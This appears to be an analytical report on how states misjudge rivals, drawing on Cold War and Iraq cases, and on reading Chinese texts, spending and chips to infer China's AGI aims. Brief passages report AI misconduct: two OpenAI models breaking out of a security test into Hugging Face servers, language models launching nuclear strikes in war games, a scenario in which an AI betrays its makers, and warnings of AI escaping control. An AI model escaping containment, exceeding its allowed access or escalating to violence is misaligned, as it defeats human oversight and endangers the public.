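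In 1961, new satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, changed most analysts' minds about the size of the Soviet missile force, but the Air Force still dissented. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), records the Air Force's four main reasons for believing that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. One was that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a large missile force. The Air Force was using its view of Soviet goals to estimate Soviet abilities. It also stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, because the services expected these projections to affect their budgets, as Bird and Bird explain in their history for the CIA, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

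The Soviet launches of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Bad intelligence was only part of the cause. A talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and puts more weight on the shock of the Soviet successes. Domestic politics also contributed. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes how John F. Kennedy consistently misrepresented the trend while seeking the presidency in 1960. Khrushchev had hoped his bluff would make Washington more accommodating, but it helped to set off a build-up that left his country far behind.

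### Soviet disbelief about biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The United States and the Soviet Union then signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme nevertheless believed that the American one had continued in secret. American pharmaceutical plants and military laboratories could have hidden it, and the treaty provided no inspections to check. American counter-intelligence had also fed Moscow false reports about secret weapons research, which may have backfired.

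The United States really had ended its offensive biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union built the largest one in history, much of it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited fear of American progress as a reason for putting performance ahead of safety. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

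It is unclear how much of this resulted from honest error. Former weapons scientists have an interest in saying they believed the other side was cheating, and Soviet generals may have wanted the weapons anyway. Still, Nixon's decision shows that a sincere renunciation can achieve little when the rival cannot check it. He gave up the weapons partly because he thought they had little military use, and Soviet officers who thought they were useful had trouble believing that he meant it.

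### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This belief rested on good evidence, including reports from a well-placed Egyptian source, and had once been true. But by late 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided to fight for limited gains with the weapons he had, by crossing the Suez Canal under cover of anti-aircraft missiles.

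When Egyptian and Syrian troops massed the following autumn, Israeli analysts attributed the Egyptian movements to an exercise and the Syrian ones to fear of an Israeli attack. A scare that spring had made them more confident. Israel had raised its readiness but no attack came, and the head of military intelligence, who had played down the danger, seemed to have been right. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers in under three weeks.

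The Israelis had a fairly accurate idea of what weapons Egypt lacked, but they misjudged what Sadat wanted. Knowing that Egypt lacked bombers made that mistake worse. Someone could make the same error by inferring from China's shortage of advanced chips that its leaders cannot be serious about AGI, since those leaders might pursue it with the chips they have.

In 1968, Jervis recommended that governments employ devil's advocates, preferably people who believe the unpopular view. He thought Washington might have been less surprised by the attack on Pearl Harbor if it had assigned someone in 1941 to argue that Japan would strike there. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its prevailing assessments.

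### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983 NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer, in which staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack. Since 1981 the KGB had been asking its officers abroad to watch for signs of a planned first strike, such as government offices with lights on late at night. Officers sent in reports of such signs even when they doubted them. The United States was also about to put missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes.

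NATO had no plan to attack. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, and the exercise ended without incident. The episode added some risk of nuclear war, and historians still disagree about how much.

A review for the president's intelligence advisory board in 1990 concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations on a hair trigger. Nate Jones, who has published many of the declassified records, also takes the danger seriously. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on Eastern bloc archives, argues that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and that the war scare is largely a myth. CIA analysts reached a similar view in 1984. Much of the alarming testimony comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was working for Britain. His knowledge of what the KGB had ordered its officers to look for is poor evidence of what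 the Politburo believed.

The American misperception is less in doubt. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. As Jervis would have predicted, he had assumed they could see that he did not intend to attack.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002–03

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought so because Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that most of the agencies believed were for enriching uranium, a defector had described mobile germ laboratories, and Iraq had long obstructed inspectors. The tubes were for rockets, and the defector had invented his story. After the invasion, American-led investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed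 about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

An earlier mistake in the opposite direction helps explain this one. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than intelligence agencies had thought, and analysts did not want to underestimate it again. Jervis had warned that people who remember the past are likely to make the opposite mistake.

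The analysts also misread Iraqi secrecy. Saddam Hussein told his interrogators that he had been evasive partly because he feared looking weak to Iran. Chinese secrecy about AI could likewise have several explanations, including fear of further American export controls.

### China's nuclear build-up

A similar dispute is under way about China's nuclear weapons, and the answer is not yet known. The nuclear specialist Hui Zhang (2026) estimates in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has 620 today. China has built some 320 missile silos since 2020, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

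Many people in Washington conclude that China wants to match the United States in nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Red alert* (2026) describes a country "sprinting toward nuclear parity", and the Heritage Foundation's *Advantage Over Parity* interprets China's nuclear expansion as a sign that Beijing will not accept American superiority. Some think even the official numbers are too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, cites an estimate that China has enough plutonium for 860 to 1,300 weapons. This is the most China could build with that plutonium, and American analysts went wrong in 1960 partly because they reasoned from what Soviet factories could produce.

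Zhang reads the Chinese-language sources differently. On his account, China has always based the size of its force on whichever country its leaders considered the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main enemy, and feared that American missiles and missile defences could together leave them unable to retaliate. In 2015–16 they decided how large the new force would be. Zhang thinks China cannot reach parity.

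So far most of the evidence fits both readings. A government would build silos if it wanted parity or if it feared losing its missiles in a first strike. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports a Pentagon finding that China launched several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024. This could be practice for an attack, or for launching vulnerable missiles before an enemy's warheads arrive.

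Jervis advised officials to decide beforehand what evidence would count against their theories. Zhang's account implies that China will build warheads more slowly if the United States limits its missile defences. If China still kept building towards the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile, that would count against his account. But if Washington expands its defences, both theories predict more Chinese warheads, so officials would lose the best way to tell which is right.

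Beijing's motives may also be mixed. The Heritage Foundation cites work by David Logan and Phillip Saunders that compares six explanations for China's nuclear buildup. They find that China most likely wants a secure ability to retaliate and a shield for conventional operations, but they see prestige becoming more important and possibly leading China to seek parity in the long run. The new force could be dangerous even if its purpose is defensive. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concludes that China still appears to follow its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, but that a stronger arsenal gives it more freedom of action in a war over Taiwan.

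War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likens current American warnings of a "deterrence gap" to the missile gap. The comparison is a fair warning about political incentives, but it is not evidence about China. Most of the missiles attributed to the Soviet Union in 1960 did not exist, whereas China's silos do, and the dispute is over their purpose.

### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases show how errors arise, but not how often they occur. Historians write about spectacular failures and have little reason to study the many occasions when a government judged its rival correctly. Ten cases in which a state badly overrated a rival's hostility would mean an error rate of 50% if governments had made 20 judgements of this kind, but 0.5% if they had made 2,000. Nobody has counted the judgements, so Jervis was giving an impression when he wrote that exaggerated fear seemed more common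 than complacency.

The period a historian chooses can reverse the lesson. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) complained that the missile gap had created a myth that Americans always overestimated the Soviet Union. He found that they had underestimated how many missiles and bombers it would deploy for a much longer period. An analyst who lowered every estimate of Chinese ambition because of the missile gap would therefore have no basis for choosing the size of the adjustment, or even its direction.

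AI also differs from the weapons in most of these cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private organisations develop much of it, and that its progress is fast and hard to foresee.

The first two differences make it much harder to correct a mistake. Satellites could settle the missile gap because an ICBM launcher has one purpose and analysts could photograph the places where launchers might be. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a frontier model or answering a bank's customers. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, where Soviet officials could see American laboratories and still be wrong about what went on inside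 them. AI also leaves less time to detect a change, because a company can change what it is training without building anything. Even a simple Soviet launch complex took at least two years to build, according to a 1961 American estimate published by the State Department, which gave satellites a long time to find it.

Hatz argues that nuclear history remains useful despite such differences, partly as a warning about what will not work. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If Washington proposed freezing AI development while American companies were ahead, Chinese officials could easily draw the same conclusion, even if the Americans making the offer were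 mainly worried about losing control of the technology.

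## Reading official Chinese documents and speeches

The Chinese Communist Party governs partly by circulating texts. Officials who have never met Xi Jinping work out what he wants from speeches, plans and newspaper articles, and misreading them can damage their careers. Foreign analysts can study many of the same texts, but the wording is repetitive and vague, and Chinese writers use their main term for AGI in two different senses.

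### How to read a Party text

Specialists usually check five things. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 makes a convenient example.

1. Which body issued the text, and how high does it rank? A speech by Xi outranks anything from a ministry.
2. Who wrote it, and for whom? Xi was speaking to foreign guests at a meeting on global governance, so he had reason to stress cooperation. He may tell his own planners something else.
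3. Which fixed phrases does it contain, and have they changed? Party writers reuse approved wording on purpose, so a change is seldom an accident. Xi compared AI to a champion horse that should run both fast and steadily, which puts growth and safety on an equal footing.
4. What does it leave out that similar texts included?
5. Do lower bodies repeat the line? If they do, they have taken it as an instruction.

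Xi's July wording spread quickly. Within two days a commentator for *Qiushi*'s website (2026) had written an essay on his horse metaphor, *Let AI Run Both Fast and Steady*. Xi had also asked four questions, the first of which was how people should live with machines that start to think. In August the Jiangsu Party journal *Qunzhong* asked scholars to answer them in turn, and academics and officials were still quoting them in late November.

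This repetition shows that people have received the line, but they may not agree on what it means. In *Answering the Questions of the Age on AI* (2026), published in *Qunzhong*, Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, asked whether humans could stay in charge of something smarter than they are. He expected the relationship to be dangerous until people treated each other better. In *Building a Complete System of AI Governance* (2026), written for the Central Party School's newspaper *Study Times*, Liu Wenqiang, Party secretary of an electronics-industry research institute, answered the same question by saying that AI is still a tool. Both men were responding to a question Xi had raised, and his question doesn't show which answer he prefers.

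### Which texts carry the most authority

| Source | Who controls it | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readouts and Xi's speeches | The Party's top leaders | The agreed direction, in general terms |
| State Council documents | The cabinet | The tasks that ministries and provinces have to carry out |
| *Qiushi* and *People's Daily* | The Party's Central Committee | How the Party explains its policy, and which opinions it allows in its own pages |
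| Ministry documents and ministers' essays | One ministry | That ministry's priorities, and its case for a larger role |
| *PLA Daily* | The military leadership | What officers may discuss, and which problems their superiors want solved |
| Think-tank and university writing | The authors and their employers | The range of permitted debate |

The ranking is rough. For example, a professor's signed column in *People's Daily* carries less weight than an editorial in the same paper. High-ranking documents also seldom contain useful detail. A sentence from the Politburo can authorise many policies without specifying any of them, while a ministry may state in a call for proposals how many chips it will pay for.

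A reader who ignores rank can find support for almost any view. In September 2026 the minister of state security published a long warning about AI. About a week later, a *Beijing Youth Daily* column by Yu Yongjie (2026), *The People Holding the "Deadly Weapon" Are the Ones to Fear*, described fear of an AI apocalypse as a Western problem caused by letting capital control governments. The same month, a Chinese website circulated an essay by the senior Party theorist Wang Weiguang. *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, the English version by David Cowhig (2026), maintains that humanity can create AI and will surely be able to control it. Someone who translated only one of the three could form a confident but wrong idea of "the Chinese view".

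### One term with two meanings

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* is ambiguous because *tongyong* can mean "general" or "in general use". A chatbot is already *tongyong* in the looser sense because it handles many tasks, while a system that only recognises faces is not.

The Politburo first used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when it called for developing the technology and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The "Skeptic" in a 2025 ChinaTalk debate with a "Believer" on whether China was racing to AGI traced how the phrase was used lower in the hierarchy. A *People's Daily* op-ed cited the Politburo meeting a couple of months later and distinguished specialised AI from general AI, which can do several things. The industry ministry included the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects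 it described involved data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of around 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong pooled computing power for large models, but mostly intended it for uses such as healthcare and urban management. The officials who had to fund this work seem mainly to have understood the phrase as general-purpose AI.

In an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Matthew Johnson draws the opposite conclusion from the record. He argues that AGI has moved from a distant research goal to an explicit policy aim. His main evidence is as follows.

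- The State Council's 2017 AI plan included theory and mathematical models for *tongyong rengong zhineng*.
- In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI.
- In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities.
- In 2023 Beijing's government promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems.
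- In April 2025 Shanghai invited work on five branches of the subject, and Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI.
- In August 2025 the State Council's AI+ policy set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Some of this is hard to explain on the general-purpose reading. China already had general-purpose models by 2023, so if Beijing's city government had wanted only more of them, it would not have needed to look for new paths through brain-inspired computing. The city government and the scientists it funds apparently did want something like AGI. Johnson's account also explains why Xi keeps asking for breakthroughs in basic theory, which factories do not need to install existing software.

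But the argument is much weaker for the central leadership. Johnson cites an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 that told officials to plan "general large models and industry-specific large models" together. The contrast with "industry-specific" shows that "general" here describes a model not built for a particular industry. He also says that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions, though Xi did not use the term, and that the April 2025 session amounted to a tacit endorsement. If leaders' use of the term and their failure to use it both count as evidence, no document could count against the theory.

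Kyle Chan of the RAND Corporation reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Does China Care About AGI?* (February 2026). He found that Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI and that the account of Xi's April 2025 session did not mention it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University found little evidence of a top-down AGI effort in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025), and he too noted that the Chinese term is ambiguous. Both arguments appear in the introduction to an English translation of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a Chinese military article.

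Their reading explains why AI+ consists largely of adoption targets, and why the Politburo could drop a phrase in 2025 that it had used in 2023. It does not explain Beijing's "new paths", and it covers only the civilian record. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no insight into China's defence sector.

The surrounding words often show whether an author is using *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean AGI, which people *achieve* at some time in the future, or general-purpose AI, which they *apply* now. *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, July 2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, reported Elon Musk's fear that AI might escape human control once somebody achieves *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can only mean AGI in that context. *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, January 2026), in *People's Daily*, contrasted people's enthusiasm for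 *tongyong rengong zhineng* with their attitude to superintelligence, for which Chinese has a separate term.

The test sometimes fails. In *Guangming Daily* in August 2026, Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the AI company Zhipu, called *tongyong rengong zhineng* the commanding height of future industry. According to the newspaper's online digest, *Exploring a Chinese Path for General AI* (2026), he wanted the state to support work that touches the essence of intelligence, which sounds like AGI. He also wanted important industries to integrate the same technology, which sounds like software they could buy today. Tang may not see much difference between the two, because he thinks today's large models lead to AGI. He would also benefit from public money for either.

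| Text | How it uses the term | Likelier meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo, spring 2023 | Calls for its development and an innovation ecosystem | Unclear; later explanations suggest general-purpose AI |
| *People's Daily* op-ed, 2023 | Contrasts it with specialised AI | General-purpose AI |
| Industry ministry funding round | Groups it with the metaverse and robots | General-purpose AI |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | Seeks "new paths" towards it | AGI, at least in part |
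| Zhong Yan, July 2026 | Fears what happens once somebody achieves it | AGI |
| Tang Jie, August 2026 | Wants fundamental research and industrial use | Both |

### A military article that plainly means AGI

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* published an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the military's first large computer system for war games. They wrote out *tongyong rengong zhineng* once and then used the English letters "AGI" throughout, so they clearly meant artificial general intelligence.

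Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than "enable" existing weapons to work better, because it would speed up science itself and react faster than people can. The Chinese word for "enable", *funeng*, is also the standard word in China's economic policy for what AI does for industry.

- **Would AGI end war?** It might reduce miscalculation, but it could also make leaders overconfident. If it favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas.
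- **Would it be the ultimate deterrent?** Only if commanders let it fire weapons, and Rong and Hu doubt that anyone should hand machines that decision. They cite war games in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks.
- **Would it change the nature of war?** Its forms would change, but war would still be a way to compel an enemy. AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values.
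- **Would it overturn the theory of war?** It could help to reinterpret the classics but cannot grasp the practical side.

They also ask whether people could supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves, and finish by telling officers to prepare for an adversary to use AGI in a surprise attack.

The article is good evidence that, by the beginning of 2025, well-placed Chinese military thinkers understood AGI in much the way American laboratories do and worried about losing control of it. Its writers feared an enemy's AGI at least as much as they wanted their own. But it appeared on page 7, in a column on future warfare that had carried more than 70 instalments by April 2023, and it raised questions rather than announcing a programme.

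Its English translator found no visible follow-up. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as buying and deploying DeepSeek's models. By November 2026, *PLA Daily* was again using the word that Rong and Hu had objected to, in Li Shuwu's *Intelligent Technology Enables the Application of Military Theory* (2026). A week later in the same newspaper, Zhang Xicheng (2026) argued in *Strive to Be First on the Intelligentised Track* that China has no choice but to try to come first. Zhang is concerned with how the military uses AI, rather than with AGI. He complains that units with new equipment still plan operations by old habits, that data does not flow between systems and that too few officers understand algorithms. Chinese officials can sincerely talk about a race without meaning a race to AGI.

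### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration runs, according to a report by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). The essay's most obvious readers are the officials who regulate the internet. A minister's signed essay in another agency's magazine is authoritative about his ministry's outlook, but it is not binding as a regulation would be.

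The financial site JRJ published Chen's six risks in Chinese (2026). The first is that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against the Party. The others are automated hacking, espionage and data leaks, foreign monopolies on technology, disruption to how officials govern society, and the transformation of warfare. He does not list loss of human control over AI.

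Chen's job explains much of this order, and a science minister might have written a different list. Chen's ministry exists to find foreign enemies, and Jervis's point that some agencies consider suspicion their business applies to it as much as to the CIA.

The fixed phrases in Chen's September essay show what he is borrowing. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen opens by quoting Xi's April 2025 instructions and then sets out eight points of Xi's guidance. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, notes that Chen also repeats language from Xi's July speech. One example is Chen's complaint about countries that restrict technology in the name of national security. Chen also reuses his own earlier writing. Trivium China (2026) summarised an essay he had published in *Qiushi* in April, which said the war between Iran, Israel and the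 United States had shown AI at work in intelligence fusion, decision support and target recognition. The September essay lists the same three uses in the same order.

The attention to particular American models appears to be new. Chen cites Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking has entered a stage of AI against AI, with software flaws found on an industrial scale. So at least one senior Chinese official was following frontier American AI closely and saw it as a threat to China's infrastructure. An American negotiator who wanted the attention of Chen's ministry would probably do better to start with hacking than with superintelligence.

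The essay does little to settle the AGI question. Chen calls AI the main arena of technological competition and says China should use its ability to mobilise resources nationwide, but in the same point he says China should emphasise applications. Johnson could quote the recommendation to mobilise resources, and Chan could quote the one to emphasise applications.

Chinese state media presented Chen's essay more mildly to foreign readers. China Daily's English-language article, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), led with his wish for a system to prevent risks and keep AI's development healthy and orderly. An analyst who relied on it might take the essay for a general plea for safety, although Chen's first concern was the Party's political security. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) helps correct that impression by reporting the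 essay alongside Beijing's refusal to slow down.

### *Qiushi*'s warning of an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning. The warning was that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026). Matt Sheehan regards this as the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in such an authoritative outlet.

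On another reading, it expresses only the journal's own view and does not signal a change of policy. It does not call for AI development to slow down. The translation is also open to question, because some Chinese readers take *Qiushi*'s term, *zhineng baofa*, in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". The ordinary Chinese word for an explosion is *baozha*, while *baofa* covers eruptions and sudden surges. A week later, Liu used *baofa* in *Study Times* for the recent boom in AI technology, without suggesting that machines were improving themselves. But the dispute over this word matters less than the one over *tongyong*, because a threat to human survival is alarming whatever process leads to it.

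*Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee, and its editors are unlikely to have printed a warning about human extinction if they thought it would embarrass the leadership. The article is therefore good evidence that such warnings are now acceptable in Party publications. It doesn't settle whether the leadership shares the view, and looking at what came before and after the article helps in judging that.

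Earlier in the year, *Qiushi*'s publications had printed quite different views on AI. In June its sister journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* carried an essay, part of *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?* (2026), in which Yang Jianlei called AI a tool of production without consciousness and warned against treating it as a form of digital life. In July Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that loss of control was increasingly seen as a real risk. Zhong was responding to OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong cited the physicist and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, and gave the opposing view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Zhong blamed lax American regulation and said the answer was certainly not to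 stop developing AI. The November warning goes further than Zhong's article, but *Qiushi* had already begun to allow warnings of this kind.

Other outlets did not take it up at once. Three days later, *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Ai Zhiqiang and Zhu Lingling, 2026), a *Guangming Daily* article about helping poorer countries, mentioned preventing loss of control in half a sentence. Writing a week after *Qiushi*, Liu told officials not to let "subjective imaginings" that the technology would escape control lead them to restrict intelligent machines too much. Liu's institute works on industrial policy, so he had his own reasons to object. Still, commentators had adopted Xi's horse metaphor within two days, and a Party official is unlikely to contradict a line he believes the leadership has just set.

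Two articles are a small sample, and newspapers prepare some articles weeks ahead, so it proves little that the journal's warning had not been repeated by the end of November. The best evidence of a change in policy would be the same warning in a Politburo readout, a State Council document or a speech by Xi. The journal may also have timed the warning for diplomatic reasons, since Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after it appeared.

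Even if Xi agreed with every word, his agreement would not show whether he wants to reach AGI first. ChinaTalk's Believer makes the fair point that people who fear transformative AI must think it possible. But a leader who thinks it possible might race to control it or want everyone to stop. In the formal models, greater fear of disaster would make restraint more attractive to Xi only if he also believed the Americans would hold back.

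### What silence can show

Silence in official texts is evidence against a theory only if China's leaders would probably have spoken about it had it been true. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the leaders have made reaching AGI first a national priority. Official texts do not mention such a priority, and there is a 95 per cent chance that they would not mention it if it did not exist.

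If the leaders would want local officials and companies to join in, they would almost certainly announce it. Put the chance of silence at 10 per cent. The probability that the priority exists is then

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.026,

or about 3 per cent. If they would rather keep the project secret, the chance of silence might be 80 per cent, and the same calculation gives 17 per cent. The documents are therefore good evidence against a public national campaign for AGI and almost no evidence against a small secret one.

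An omission is more informative when an institution has stopped saying something it used to say. The Politburo used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023, so the term's absence in 2025 is a little more informative than if the Politburo had never used it. Even so, officials may have found a better phrase for the same thing.

Press coverage is harder to interpret because several people could be responsible for an omission. In April 2025 a group of American forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence, Chinese spies steal an American model and a Chinese AI betrays its makers. Within a day Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream Chinese outlets, ran an article about it whose timeline left out China. An American might conclude that Beijing had forbidden discussion of the race.

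The rest of the coverage does not fit that conclusion. Of nine Chinese items from the first few days, four left out the race and five kept at least some of it. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew 155,480 views, and participants argued openly about American chip controls and the scenario's hostility to China. The original English website stayed accessible. The article on Sina Finance and The Paper first appeared on WeChat under a technology outlet's name, so the cuts may reflect one writer's caution. However, most of the other items reached very few people, and censors care most about material that could mobilise a crowd, so they may have had little reason to remove these items.

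If censors began to block foreign AGI forecasts consistently, and state media all began to describe AGI in the same words, this would suggest that a senior official had decided the subject was sensitive. It still would not show whether China had started an AGI project or officials merely disliked foreigners saying that it had.

### Counting words by machine

A computer can search far more text than a person can read, but simple word counts are misleading for the term that matters most here. A search for *tongyong rengong zhineng* counts passages about Zhong's fear of runaway machines together with passages about the industry ministry's small data centres. Chinese analysts now have the same problem with American documents. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in official communications and policy documents. In *From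 "Artificial Intelligence" to "Superintelligence"*, the Chinese analyst Mei Yang (2026) saw this as a sign that Washington was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. A count of "superintelligence" in American documents would show a huge rise in its use in a single month, but much of the increase would come from applying the new term to existing AI such as chatbots, rather than from greater interest in superintelligence.

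The economists Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong introduced the Policy Change Index in 2018. It detects changes in what the editors of *People's Daily* consider important, without anyone having to choose keywords.

1. A program studies five years of articles and learns to predict, from the text, which ones the editors put on the front page.
2. The researchers test it on other articles from the same five years. They use an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the front-page articles and raises few false alarms.
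3. They test it again on articles from the next three months.
4. The gap between the two scores is the index. If the program suddenly does worse, the editors have probably changed their priorities.

If the scores were 0.80 and 0.62, for example, the index would be 0.18.

The F1 score measures how well the program predicts the front page, not how likely a jump in the index is to mean a change in policy. To judge that likelihood, Julian Chan and Zhong compared the index with known turning points in Chinese history, such as the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the reforms that began in 1978. There have been few turning points of that size, and researchers who already know the dates can easily see a match. Even five matches out of five would be weak evidence, because a method that was right only 55 per cent of the time would do as well about once in 20 attempts.

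Such an index could show that AI had moved on to the front page and perhaps that the Party was about to give it more attention. It could not distinguish articles about AGI from articles about robots in car factories, so somebody would still have to read them. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* credits the insights of earlier China specialists to long personal involvement with the country and broad humanistic learning, rather than to crude social science. Both approaches are useful, since a program can find the few articles that depart from a pattern for a good reader to explain.

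### When official texts mislead

Chinese leaders, like politicians elsewhere, choose their words for effect. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition. In a ChinaTalk debate, the Skeptic took this as evidence of caution, and the Believer replied that Ding was trying not to frighten the Americans. The statement can't settle which of them is right, because Ding could easily have made it whether or not he meant it. Boasts deserve the same suspicion, as Khrushchev's bluff about missile production showed.

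Lower-level officials also write to show loyalty or, as Liaoning did with its AI industry target, to attract investment. So ten provinces repeating the same phrase are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

Texts can also be out of date. Wang's confident essay on controlling AI began as talks in April and July 2026 but didn't circulate online until September. By then, the Hugging Face break-in had raised doubts among other Party writers. Some decisions, like the one that apparently gave the planning commission its coordinating role, never appear in a public document.

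## Inferring aims from spending, chips and regulation

Chinese leaders can easily announce any aim, but the money and chips they put into one project are no longer available for another. What they fund, buy and regulate can therefore be better evidence of their aims than what they say. But their actions also depend on what they are able to do, which makes China's comparatively low spending on frontier AI models hard to interpret. A government that does not want AGI would spend little on these models, and so would one that wants AGI but cannot get enough chips.

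Suppose China can obtain only 100,000 advanced chips a year, however much it pays. Leaders interested mainly in using AI in factories and hospitals might want 150,000, and leaders determined to reach AGI first might want two million. China would end up with 100,000 in either case, so an analyst couldn't tell from the total which aim its leaders had. The analyst would learn more from how officials share out the chips, and from what they do when more become available.

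### Where the state's money goes

The AI+ policy calls for 70 per cent integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. A January 2026 plan for manufacturing adds targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and 500 demonstration projects. These targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable the best Chinese model is, which is consistent with leaders caring most about diffusion. But provincial officials win promotion by delivering visible results, and they can count industrial agents far more easily than they can measure progress towards AGI. Leaders who wanted both diffusion and AGI might therefore still set such targets.

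In March 2026 the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. In DigiChina's collection, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, against six in the previous plan. American Affairs puts the increase at nearly fivefold. By either count, AI has become much more important to planners. Under the plan, the government will build a national network to share computing power, buy computing services and make computing cheaper for small firms. The plan mentions AGI only as something to explore, and the Chinese term it uses is ambiguous. Its proposal to explore building ultra-large computing clusters best fits an AGI effort, because developers need such clusters to train frontier models, but planners could also use them to run AI services for millions of people.

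Local subsidies are more revealing because they show how much a government will pay for each priority. American Affairs reports that Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and five times as much for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry. Beijing's city government refunds 40 per cent of the cost of computing power if it is Chinese-made, but only 30 per cent if it is foreign-made. Many cities also issue vouchers towards the cost of training models. A standard voucher, worth $140,000 to $200,000, could help a start-up adapt a model for hospitals but would cover very little of a frontier training run.

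The largest sums come from national institutions and big companies.

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (China) | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Initial capital for AI companies, with matching money from provinces |
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) | Financing for the whole industry, from chips to applications |
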